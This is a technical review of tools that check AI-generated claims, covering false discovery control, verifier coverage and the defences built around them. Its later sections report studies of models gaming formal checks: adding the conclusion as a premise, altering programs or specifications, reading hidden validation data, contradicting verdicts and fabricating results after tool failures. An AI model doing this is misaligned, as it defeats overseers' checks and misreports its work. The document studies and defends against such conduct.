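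Much of the improvement came from completing more of the analyses. In one run of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version on all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36. Wrong choices of method fell from 50 to 29, or from about 21 to 7 percent of the tasks without operational failures. Flawed data remained difficult, and the success rate there rose from 12 to only 23 percent after training.

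### Re-analysing published studies

Models can also check a published claim by reanalysing the data behind it. This involves more than recomputing a printed p-value, because the model has to choose the variables, prepare the data and write the analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do this five separate times for each of 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. Where the original data were unavailable, they used data from an attempt to repeat the study.

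Claude produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80 percent of them. It matched the size of the effect much less often. Its average estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 24 percent of studies and within 0.20 in 50 percent. GPT-5.5 came within 0.05 in 34 percent of studies, and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did so in 31 percent.

For 82 of the studies, human analysts had done the same in an earlier project:

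| Result | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

Claude's closer agreement does not show that it was more accurate. Claude and the human analysts had the same claims and the full paper. The humans could choose any defensible method, while Claude may have kept closer to the original analysis. Its instructions were to calculate the answer from the data, not copy it from the paper. Giving Claude only the abstract hardly changed how often it recovered the effect size, and a test for memorized results did not change the main findings. But abstracts usually report the main result, and earlier exposure to a study could still help a model choose a similar analysis.

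A mismatch is hard to interpret because the original authors or the model may have made a mistake, or neither may have. Even a perfect match shows only that the data give the published result, not that the effect would appear in new data. Holtdirk and colleagues therefore recommend the method for initial screening, with experts following up. They also warn that the same tools let researchers try many analyses and keep the one they like.

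### Testing many claims at once

Automated research multiplies this problem. If a system tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the 5 percent level and none is true, about 100 will look significant, as Sargsyan (2025) points out in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*. If 200 of the 2,000 are true and the tests have 64 percent power, the system will report about 128 real effects and 90 false ones, so about 41 percent of its findings will be false. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of findings that are false.

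POPPER does not control this rate. If someone gives it only false claims, every claim it accepts will be wrong, however low its error rate per claim. Huang and colleagues suggest passing its e-values to eBH, a procedure that evaluates a whole list of claims together. For K claims and a target rate α, eBH finds the largest number k for which the top k e-values are all at least K / (kα), and accepts those k claims. With ten claims and a target of 10 percent, a claim needs an e-value of at least 100 to pass alone, but four can pass together if each has at least 25. The layout claim, at 31.25, could pass only alongside at least three others. eBH remains valid even when the e-values depend on one another.

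Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried eBH on claims about how AI models behave, such as how often an image generator makes a cat orange when asked for a cat in a kitchen. When language models searched for such patterns without statistical safeguards, 40 to 95 percent of their findings were false. Testing the findings on new outputs and applying eBH brought that rate close to the 10 percent target, but also cut true discoveries by 36 percent on average. The team's own method, DISCO, made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee, partly because it sets its threshold by the number of hypotheses it actually tested, while eBH needs a number fixed in advance.

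### An error budget that code cannot skip

An agent that keeps inventing hypotheses never has a complete list to rank. Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, recommends "online" procedures for this situation, which decide on each result as it arrives. Sargsyan builds a research system around one of them, LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. The threshold for test number t is:

αₜ = γₜ × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (the sum of γₜ₋ⱼ over all earlier discoveries j)

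Here α is the target false discovery rate and W₀ is the starting budget. The γ values are shares of the budget that shrink over time and add up to at most 1. Each discovery adds new budget, which raises the thresholds of all later tests, and the next test gets the largest single share. The paper illustrates this with five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines, with α = .05 and W₀ = .005:

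| Test | p | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .00009 | .00027 | Yes |
| 2 | .04784 | .00247 | No |
| 3 | .00001 | .00057 | Yes |
| 4 | .32467 | .00290 | No |
| 5 | .13846 | .00093 | No |

The second result would have passed an ordinary test at the 5 percent level. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, LORD cut the false discovery rate from 41 to 1.1 percent, but power fell from 64 to 29 percent.

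Statistics libraries already offer LORD, but a program can fail to use it. In Sargsyan's system, one function runs the experiment, calculates the threshold, compares the p-value with it and updates the budget. The function is written in Haskell, whose compiler rejects programs that break certain rules about how data may flow. Code that uses the system cannot test a hypothesis without counting it, or compare a p-value with .05 instead of the calculated threshold.

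A proof in Lean sets out what the error control depends on:

- When a hypothesis is false, its p-value follows the distribution that the null hypothesis predicts.
- Each threshold depends only on past results.
- Each such p-value is independent of past decisions.
- The thresholds stay within the budget.

The system runs LORD with thresholds that adapt to earlier discoveries. For these thresholds, Lean confirms a slightly weaker guarantee than control of the false discovery rate. It limits the expected number of false discoveries relative to the expected number of all discoveries. The Lean proof for the false discovery rate itself covers only thresholds that do not adapt, so for the adaptive ones that guarantee still rests on a written proof by LORD's inventors, Javanmard and Montanari. The Lean proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Sargsyan found settings where rounding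 pushed a threshold slightly over budget, and used another verification tool to prove that this cannot happen with the settings in the study.

### Why leaked data defeats the budget

The budget accounts for the number of tests but assumes that each p-value is valid. In the wine example, a model writes code that learns from one part of the data, and the system then measures the improvement on another part, the *validation data*. If the code reads the validation data while learning, it can memorize the answers. A worthless idea may then get an invalid p-value of .00001 and pass even a strict threshold, although the system counted the test correctly.

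An unsuitable test causes the same failure without any leak. An earlier version of the system compared programs with a t-test that treated 30 overlapping samples of the data as independent. This test found a difference 37 percent of the time when there was none. On the wine data, it gave three ideas p-values below .0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave the five ideas p-values between .125 and 1, and none passed.

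The system therefore fixes the statistical test in advance and reserves a different part of the validation data for each hypothesis. Reusing records would be unsafe because the model sees each result before it proposes the next hypothesis. Reserving separate records uses up data quickly. With 100,000 validation records and 2,000 hypotheses, each test would get only 50 records. In another experiment, with about 720 records per test, the system found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

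Sargsyan also built a sandbox, a restricted environment that does not contain the validation files. In a test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code under instructions to maximize its validation score and load any validation data it could find. Every working program read the hidden file when run without the sandbox, and every attempt to read it inside the sandbox failed. Under ordinary instructions, no program tried to read the file, even though the model had the file's location. The released system does not yet run the sandbox automatically, and no sandbox can hide a public dataset that comes with a software library. A model can also make an idea look good by comparing it with a deliberately weak alternative, which neither the budget nor the sandbox would detect.

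## How much gets checked, and what a pass or a refusal tells you

Statcheck could read only 61 percent of the results in its validation study, and VeriFin gave no verdict on a fifth of GPT-5.5's answers to one set of questions. Anyone who relies on a checker therefore needs to know what share of claims it gave a verdict on, as well as how often those verdicts were right.

### Coverage, precision and the answers that did not pass

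*Coverage* is the share of claims or answers that a checker either passes or refutes. Suppose we check the shop note using the company's actual bonus rule but no record of the season. Claim (a) passes, the reported p-value in (d) fails, and (b) and (c) remain open, so coverage is two claims out of four, or 50 percent.

*Precision* is the share of passed answers that are correct. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) notes that neither coverage nor accuracy on the answered questions is enough by itself. A program can get full coverage by passing every answer, or perfect precision by passing a single correct one.

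It also matters what share of the answers that did not pass are correct. If that share is as high as the share among all answers, a refusal gives no reason to doubt an answer.

Feng and colleagues published enough figures to calculate this for VeriCoT, which tests whether each step of a model's reasoning follows from stated premises. The reasoning came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All figures except the number of answers are percentages.

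| Test | Answers | Passed | Correct among passed | Correct overall | Correct among not passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules and facts) | 400 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 61 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 340 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80 |
| SARA (tax law) | 367 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 79 |

The last column follows from the three before it. If *r* is the share that passed, *p* the precision and *a* the overall accuracy, then:

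correct among not passed = (*a* − *r* × *p*) / (1 − *r*)

On ProofWriter, 45.2 percent of answers passed, and 94.1 percent of those were correct, so 42.5 percent of all answers both passed and were correct. Since 75.8 percent of all answers were correct, another 33.3 percent were correct but did not pass. This means that 61 percent of the 54.8 percent that did not pass were correct.

On ProofWriter, a pass raises the chance that the answer is correct from 76 to 94 percent, and a refusal lowers it to 61 percent. On the biomedical and tax tests, a refusal lowers the chance by only about one percentage point. Discarding every refused tax answer would remove about 245 correct answers along with 66 wrong ones. A pass on these two tests raises the chance only slightly, and the increase could be random variation because only about 86 biomedical and 56 tax answers passed.

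VeriCoT tests the reasoning, which can contain a bad step even if the answer is right. In one ProofWriter puzzle, Claude correctly concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit, but its reasoning included the claim that no animal eats another except where the puzzle mentions it. Nothing in the puzzle supports this claim, so VeriCoT refused the reasoning, even though the conclusion did not depend on that claim.

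A single "accuracy" figure is ambiguous. For VeriCoT on ProofWriter, it could be 94 percent (the precision), 76 percent (the model's own score), or 64 percent (the score if every refusal counts as a prediction that the answer is wrong). Counting refusals this way gives 36 percent on the biomedical questions, where a program that passed every answer would score 81 percent. Amazon's "up to 99%" leaves out coverage. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's researchers aimed first for that level of soundness and second for approving as many correct answers as possible.

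Papers also define "coverage" differently. *VeriSimpl* (2026), which describes a system that translates optimization problems for a solver, defines it as the share of *correct* answers that the system fully verifies. With GPT-4o, more than 90 percent of the verified answers were correct on average. *VeriSimpl* argues that coverage of 20 to 30 percent can still save a good deal of manual checking.

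### Why checkers leave so much undecided

A vague claim such as "The campaign went well" can't be tested until someone decides what counts as going well. Amazon's service gives no firm verdict when too few of its translations of a claim agree. According to AWS, raising the agreement threshold produces fewer but more accurate findings.

Steps without enough supporting premises, such as the remark about the animals, were the most common reason for failure in VeriCoT. Everyday writing leaves out more premises than puzzles do.

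**Claims outside the supported logic.** VeriCoT could not translate a step in a tax answer that said there "might be jurisdictional implications", because its formulas cannot express possibility. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) describes a system that uses a hand-written English grammar to work out a sentence's possible meanings, then uses Z3 to test whether a model's formula matches one of them. Given correct formulas for ProofWriter sentences, the system confirmed 77.8 percent and abstained on the rest, either because its rules did not cover the construction or because it had not finished searching the possible meanings.

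No program can settle every question in first-order logic, and *ExVerus* (2026) notes that SMT solving is inherently incomplete for formulas with "all" and "some". Commercial services also have to answer quickly, so AWS returns "too complex" for texts that would take too long to check.

Formal tools cannot use facts that no formal source records. For example, no causal procedure can adjust for the season if nobody recorded it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, includes a program that abstains when its databases contain no matching record, which happened for 12 to 14 percent of entries. The program could abstain on a genuine but obscure paper as well as on an invented one.

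Translation can be a much bigger obstacle than computing time. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, had a small model write 32 solutions to each of 378 competition problems. A second model translated up to four different answers per problem into Lean, and a program looked for proofs. This is what happened to the 1,403 answers:

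| Outcome | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No Lean statement | 53% |
| A statement that Lean could not interpret | 18% |
| A well-formed statement without a proof | 19% |
| A proof | 10% |
| Out of time | 0% |

Many of these answers were wrong and should not have had a proof. But when the researchers replaced the translating model with one trained to write Lean proofs, the share of problems with at least one proved answer rose from 28 to 79 percent. The answers had not changed, so the original translator had caused most of the missing proofs. For similar reasons, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows the convention of separately reporting how many translations run and how many of those give the right answer.

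### What to do with each kind of refusal

A refusal can mean that a claim is false or that nobody has managed to test it, and the right response depends on which it means.

| Result | What it means | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The claim is false if the premises are true and the translation is faithful. | Withhold the claim, look at the premises it conflicts with, and correct whichever is wrong. |
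| Not entailed | The premises leave the claim open. | Look for the missing premise in a reliable source, ask the user, or publish the claim with a caveat. |
| Not translatable | The checker has not tested the claim. | Reword it, send it to a person, or extend the checker's vocabulary if such claims are common. |
| Out of time | The checker has not settled the claim. | Split or simplify the problem, allow more time, and otherwise mark the claim as unchecked. |

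The verdict on claim (c), "not identifiable", calls for much the same response as "not entailed". The company could look for records of the season or run an experiment.

Even a contradiction needs checking, because a model may have supplied one of the premises. In one of VeriCoT's biomedical examples, an answer stated that certain channels in cell membranes let large drug molecules through. The source gave a limit of 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. The two conflicted only because a model had added, as common sense, the premise that all such drug molecules are heavier than 1,000 daltons. An expert should check that premise before the answer is rejected.

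Failing to prove a claim does not refute it. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Neuro-Formal Verification* that an unproved goal is evidence about the search for a proof, not about the program under test.

This distinction also matters for automatic correction. Clark and Katz's system asks the model for a new formula only if the old one is malformed or matches none of the meanings the system could derive. If the check is inconclusive, the system stops, because the formula may be right.

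Operators should also read the findings for individual claims. AWS sets an answer's overall result to the worst finding among its claims, and ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than a contradiction. An answer with one ambiguous claim and one false claim would therefore be rated "ambiguous" overall, and an operator who saw only that rating would miss the contradiction.

### What abstaining gains and costs

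Lahiri's August 2026 study compares a system that can abstain with a model judge that always answers. The 206 test items are Python programs, half correct and half buggy, each paired with a property it should satisfy. GPT-5.6 Sol translates the program and the property into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model has to finalize its assumptions about the inputs and Python's library functions before it receives the property, so it cannot tailor them to make the proof easier.

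The system first tries to prove that the program violates the property on some particular input. If that fails, it tries to prove that the program satisfies the property. If both attempts fail, it abstains.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Precision of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or abstain | 118 | 10 | 78 | 92% |
| Model judge | 148 | 58 | 0 | 72% |

The system abstained on 38 percent of the items. It gave 30 fewer right verdicts than the judge and 48 fewer wrong ones. This is an improvement unless a missing verdict is nearly as harmful as a wrong one.

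Dafny's advantage over the judge came almost entirely from rejections. The judge accepted only 49 programs, and 47 of them were correct. That is a slightly better rate than for Dafny's proofs of correctness, of which 72 out of 77 were right. But the judge rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs. The study did not test a judge that answers only when confident, which might have narrowed the gap.

Dafny's verifier had to be combined with restrictions on what the model could write. When an agent could write the Dafny program freely, it "proved" 98 percent of the correct programs and 98 percent of the buggy ones. In most of the false proofs, it had rewritten the code.

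Abstaining can also remove far more right answers than wrong ones. Clark and Katz used their system to block any logic problem in which it could not confirm every sentence. Every remaining answer was correct, but these answers covered only 25.5 percent of the questions on ProofWriter, and 70.2 and 56.7 percent on the similar tests RuleTaker and PrOntoQA. On ProofWriter, using the first translation that ran, without checking its meaning, answered 76.5 percent of questions correctly and about 13 percent incorrectly. Compared with that, blocking removed about 13 wrong answers and 51 right ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

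Difficult material that lowers coverage can also lower precision. Lahiri's system did worst on programs that import modules or use unusual built-in functions, where it gave four right verdicts and four wrong ones. In the study by Bourigault and colleagues, answers chosen because they had a proof were always correct on the easiest problems but correct only 74 percent of the time on the hardest. Average precision across easy and hard problems can therefore overstate how reliable a pass is on a hard one.

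### How errors add up across the steps

Suppose extraction is right for 95 percent of claims, formalization for 90 percent and reporting for 98 percent, and the checker itself never makes a mistake. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that get through every step correctly is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

This assumes every claim goes to the right checker. The share falls to 79 percent with a router that is right 94 percent of the time, the rate measured for VERGE. Even without routing errors, the chance that all four claims in the shop note are handled correctly is about 49 percent.

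The errors may not be independent, because a long or ambiguous sentence is harder to extract, translate and report. The share of claims handled correctly at every step would be 90 percent if all the errors fell on the same claims, and 83 percent if no two errors fell on the same claim.

An error in the material being checked can also get copied into the check. One of Lahiri's buggy programs was supposed to return the largest number in a list but added 1 to it. When the model defined Python's `max` function for Dafny, it copied the program's loop, including the extra 1. The program then matched the definition, so Dafny accepted the proof.

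Error rates can also differ between true and false claims, as LeanSide's did. Its accuracy on incorrect proof steps was only 81 percent. If formalization were right for the same share of false claims, the three steps would handle 75 percent of those claims correctly.

The 16 percent of claims where an error occurs are not all false passes. Some errors do not change the verdict, and others turn a pass into a refusal, as most of VeriFin's did. Finding out how often a pass is wrong requires comparing a sample of passed claims with the original text.

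In work by Bourigault and colleagues, an automated check found that 74 percent of the statements proved in Lean were true and not trivial. After manually reviewing 45 examples, they estimated that only about 43 percent expressed the original problem. For one problem whose answer was 129, the theorem stated only that some number greater than 125 equals 129.

Checking passes for errors requires a reasonably large sample. If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen passes, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent.

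## What models do when a checker does not pass their claim

Under the company's two-month rule, the solver leaves claim (b) open, because sales of 480 and 552 do not entail a bonus. The verdict usually goes back to the model that wrote the note, which can respond in six ways:

| Response | Example for claim (b) | Acceptable? | What a log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim | "This shop has not met the two-month condition." | Yes | A new claim, the same premises and a pass |
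| Withdraw the claim | The note no longer mentions a bonus. | Yes, if nothing else in the note depends on it | No such claim in the final text |
| Report failure | "The rule and the sales figures do not settle whether this shop gets a bonus." | Yes | A final text that matches the refusal |
| Weaken the claim until it passes | "This shop gets a bonus if it qualifies." | Only if the reader also gets the weaker claim | A new formula that excludes less than the old one |
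| Change the premises | The model adds "shops that run a campaign get the bonus". | Only if a reliable source supports the new premise | Different premises before and after the refusal |
| Contradict the verdict | "The solver confirmed the bonus." | No | A final text that conflicts with the last verdict |

A claim that did not pass at first can pass later because the model corrected it, weakened it or changed a premise. To tell which happened, an operator needs a log with every version of the claim, premises and formula, each verdict, and the final text.

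### Whether models force a proof

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, April 2026) tested whether models mistranslate a problem to get a proof accepted. The test used 303 short logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar set called Multi-LogiEval. For each problem, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each had to write the premises and the conclusion in Lean, then prove the conclusion or its opposite. If Lean rejected the file, the model received the error messages and could try again. The researchers ran every condition three times.

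They use *formalization gaming* to mean an unfaithful translation that makes a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not. The definition covers only the outcome, so it does not require showing that the model intended to cheat. A mistranslation that makes a proof fail does not count.

In the main tests, the model wrote the translation and the proof together under one of three conditions:

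- Free: the model decided whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain.
- Directed: the model received each problem twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. It could also report failure.
- Nudged: the model received the directed instructions plus a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The prompt no longer included an example of a reported failure.

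If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation cannot allow proofs of both a claim and its negation. Proofs of both therefore mean that at least one translation is wrong.

Both models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. In FOLIO, the conclusion is true in 72 of the 203 problems, so a model told to prove the conclusion true should report failure on the other 64.5 percent. GPT-5 reported failure on 65.7 percent without the hint and 61.7 percent with it. In the free condition, 94 to 98 percent of the two models' "true" and "false" answers were right.

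The hint had some effect. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, examined 124 wrong answers from the three conditions. It found an unfaithful translation behind 17 of the 49 errors made with the hint and 12 of the 75 others. The remaining 95 are puzzling, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer. Some probably come from ambiguous questions or wrong labels, and the judge may have missed some mistranslations.

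### Locking the translation before the proof

One possible safeguard is to finalize the translation before the model starts on the proof. Kim and colleagues had the model first write the premises and conclusion in Lean with the proof left blank. In a second stage, the model received this file and the original text, with instructions to fill in the proof and change nothing else.

GPT-5 added premises in 107 of its 909 runs. The judge classified 105 of these cases:

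| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the text does not state | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the text or common knowledge | 13 |
| A premise that creates a contradiction | 12 |
| A mistranslated premise | 2 |
| A faithful premise | 2 |

Once the conclusion is a premise, the proof is trivial and Lean correctly accepts it. GPT-5 tended to add premises after failed attempts. On problems where it added premises in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without added premises.

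DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked premises only twice, and its errors came earlier, in the translation. In one problem, the text states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the premise that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most at those Games. DeepSeek-R1 translated the sentence about Tokyo as if it were the conclusion, although it wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof succeeded, and the model answered "true". Comparing the two stages could not reveal the error, because both contained the same wrong premise.

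On the same problem, GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, could not derive the conclusion, and added it as a premise. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain" and wrote that the added premise was illegitimate. Counting accepted proofs would wrongly record this as a success, even though the model's final answer was honest.

When the translation was locked, the share of "true" and "false" answers that were right fell to between 70 and 91 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that this design may have caused some of the unfaithful proofs, because the model was not allowed to repair a poor translation. The model was only instructed to leave the translation unchanged. It returned a complete new file, and a program checked for changes afterwards. Software that enforced the lock would have rejected all 107 files with added premises.

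### What the tests could have missed

Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming when the model wrote the translation and proof together, but they warn that their methods miss some unfaithful translations. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The model mentioned this reading in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it answered "true". The correct answer was "false", and the judge did not notice the substitution. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found that it had missed six errors and wrongly flagged some formulas that were logically equivalent to the text. Some correct answers may also rest on unfaithful translations. The study covers only two models, both from 2025, and did not test stronger pressure to cheat.

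Che and colleagues applied more pressure when testing ProofPatch, their tool for reviewing Lean statements. They altered 50 theorems, making most of them false, then locked them and asked Qwen3.5-122B to prove them. In 78 of 100 runs, the model returned the file unchanged. In 11, it proved an altered statement that was still true, and in six it returned a file that Lean could not process. The other five files broke the rules. One restored a premise that the researchers had removed, and four left the proof blank.

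When the instructions forbade giving up, the model honestly refused, by returning the file unchanged, only 25 times. More often, it returned a file that Lean could not process (55 times), and eight times it returned one that broke the rules. ProofPatch rejected all 13 rule-breaking files from the two tests.

### Changing the program or its specification

In program verification, a model can also change the program itself. A verifier such as Dafny's often needs annotations that help with the proof, in addition to the program and its specification. The most important is the *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop. After a rejection, the model is supposed to change only the annotations, but it usually rewrites the whole file.

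*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a case in which a model changed a line of the user's program that set a counter to *a* + 1, setting it to *a* instead. The verification then succeeded, but not for the program the user had supplied. DafnyPro catches such changes by removing the annotations and comparing the remaining code with the original, and it rejects the file if the two differ. According to Banerjee and colleagues, undetected changes of this kind inflated some earlier success rates.

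A system can also revise the specification after a rejection. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) describes a system that writes specifications for existing code. If the verifier rejects a statement about the program's output, a model uses the counterexample to write a new one. This is reasonable if the program is correct, but if it has a bug, the new statement may describe the bug or be too weak to rule it out.

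*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how little a weak specification can guarantee with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass.

They also reproduced another team's method using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted ones had no condition on the output. The example in the model's prompt had no such condition either, so the model was not gaming the verifier. Even so, a high acceptance rate can be misleading when the verifier has almost nothing to prove about the result.

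Removing a rejected statement is safe if the goal stays the same. DafnyPro deletes invariants that it cannot prove, then tests whether the rest are enough to prove the original specification. Deletion can still make a proof fail. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (2025) describes how a system called AutoSpec deleted the invariant that *x* is never negative. The invariant was correct, but it depended on an input condition that AutoSpec had not yet written. Without the invariant, the verifier could not prove the result.

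More precise feedback can lead to a genuine correction. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop that raises or lowers a number *a* by 1 in each of *m* passes. The goal is to prove that *a* ends up between −*m* and *m*. The model's first invariants were true but did not set an upper limit on the loop counter *j*.

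When the feedback was only that the invariants were insufficient, the model proposed the goal itself as an invariant. GPT-5's most common addition was similar, but here the verifier rejected the proposal because an invariant must itself be proved. If *a* is already *m*, one more pass could raise it to *m* + 1, so the statement is not guaranteed to remain true after each pass.

Li and colleagues had the model explain its reasoning, translated the steps into formulas and tested them with a solver. The solver rejected the step from "*j* is greater than *m*" to "*j* equals *m* + 1". Given that specific error, the model added the missing limit, and the proof succeeded. Their tool, LORIS, solved 445 of 460 test programs.

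Here too, models may fail honestly much more often than they cheat. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add the annotations needed to verify 303 C functions. Only 31.4 percent of the results passed verification, but the models preserved the behaviour of the code in 91.0 percent of cases and the meaning of the specified conditions in 92 percent. The models may have made the remaining changes by accident, but an operator would still need to catch them.

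### Comparing versions automatically

Several systems now block forbidden changes without relying on the model to cooperate. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a script that looks for known ways of bypassing the verifier and can prevent edits to the specification. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that computes a hash of every Lean statement before a model starts work. A hash is a short code that will almost certainly change if the statement does. When the model stops, the system computes the hashes again. If any differ, it rejects the work and tells the model to restore the original statements.

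Comparing only the visible text would miss some changes of meaning, as with ProofPatch's approvals, so the comparison should use Lean's internal form of each statement. Even that comparison cannot show whether the original Lean statement was a faithful translation.

### Contradicting the verdict

A model can misreport a checker's result even when it leaves the formula and premises unchanged. In June 2026, Huang and Deng tested five small open models that had received a correct, independently verified verdict on a logical formula. Under pressure from the user, Llama 3.1 8B contradicted the verdict in 62 percent of cases, Qwen 2.5 14B in 23 percent, Gemma 3 12B in 17 percent, and gpt-oss-20B in none. DeepSeek-R1-8B tried to solve the formula again instead of reporting the verdict, and ran out of time. These rates are approximate because each model had only 40 cases, and the study did not include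 any leading commercial models.

Misleading text in a model's input can also make the model reverse a verdict. Warning the model in advance reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

A model can quote the verdict correctly and then conclude the opposite, much as the models that named a causal trap still endorsed the claim. A monitor therefore has to check the model's conclusion against the one the verdict implies, as well as checking the quotation. But a program that can work out the right conclusion can also print it directly, as Huang and Deng recommend, so that the model has no chance to change it.

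For claim (b), a fixed template could print "The bonus rule and the sales figures do not settle whether this shop gets a bonus." A template works whenever a fixed rule can turn the checker's verdict into an answer, as with a yes-or-no question. It does not correct a mistranslated formula, and any text the model adds around the printed verdict could still contradict it.

### Accepting a false result

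A model that always defers to its tools will repeat their mistakes. In September 2026, Yang, Song and colleagues, in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool for running code. They secretly multiplied or divided each number in the tool's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

On average, the models gave the false result as their answer 35.5 percent of the time, and 33.5 percent of the time on problems they could solve without the tool. With much larger errors, the overall rate fell only to 24.5 percent. The table gives the results for the smaller errors, in percent.

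| Model | Correct without the tool | Gave the false result | Gave the false result on problems it could solve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4 | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Arithmetic skill does not explain the differences between models, since GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash did about equally well without the tool. The source of the number mattered much more. Six models adopted 40.2 percent of false results from the tool but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output, though the two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model could use the tool.

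Some models repeated the false number even when their reasoning mentioned the problem. When two Qwen reasoning models gave a false result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of runs and the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Across the arithmetic test and a similar one with web search, only 4.2 percent of the answers that used false information included a warning to the user. The arithmetic test did not include the largest commercial models, but in a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false answers.

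Yang and colleagues also tried different instructions with six of the models. Telling the models to verify suspicious results with further tool use reduced their adoption of false calculations from 40.2 to 30.4 percent, and they remained almost perfectly accurate when the tool worked. Telling them to disclose conflicts reduced adoption only to 38.6 percent.

Calculators rarely return false numbers, but a checker can be given a formula or inputs that don't match the claim. For example, most of the GPT-5.5 answers that VeriFin rejected were right, so replacing them all with VeriFin's figures would have introduced far more errors than it corrected. A model with good reason to doubt a verdict should report both the verdict and its reason for doubting it, so that someone can examine the formula and inputs.

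### Inventing an answer after a tool failure

Sometimes a tool returns no result, or only part of one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault and compared the final answers with the correct ones. Across 2,100 runs, 45.6 percent of answers were correct and 37.1 percent were honest failures. The other 17.3 percent presented wrong or unsupported values as fact, which they call fabrication.

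Fabrication rates varied widely with the kind of fault. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1 percent of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3 percent in fabrication. When a tool returned partial or degraded data without an error message, 38.3 percent ended in fabrication. In one case, a model received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this case, because the model had correctly added the rows it received, but it still gave the reader a false total without warning.

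Kaynar and colleagues isolated the effect of the tool's message by changing only what the tool returned at the same point in each task. Fabrication occurred in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8 percent when it returned an empty result and 16.0 percent when it returned an explicit denial.

Instructing models to be honest reduced fabrication only when the failure was visible. Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent after permission denials, but went from 38 to 40 percent after models received partial data. A model cannot report a gap it has not noticed, and written reasoning seems to help models notice gaps, since overall fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent without it.

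A monitor that combined a stronger model with code checks reduced overall fabrication to 10.8 percent and raised the share of correct answers to 56.3 percent. The code tested whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tool's output or followed from it. With partial data, fabrication fell only to 32.1 percent, because a total can match the rows the model received even if half the table is missing.

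A formal checker should report how many results it checked along with its verdicts. A message such as "six results checked, four unread" lets the model report that four results were not checked, which it could not tell from "no errors found".

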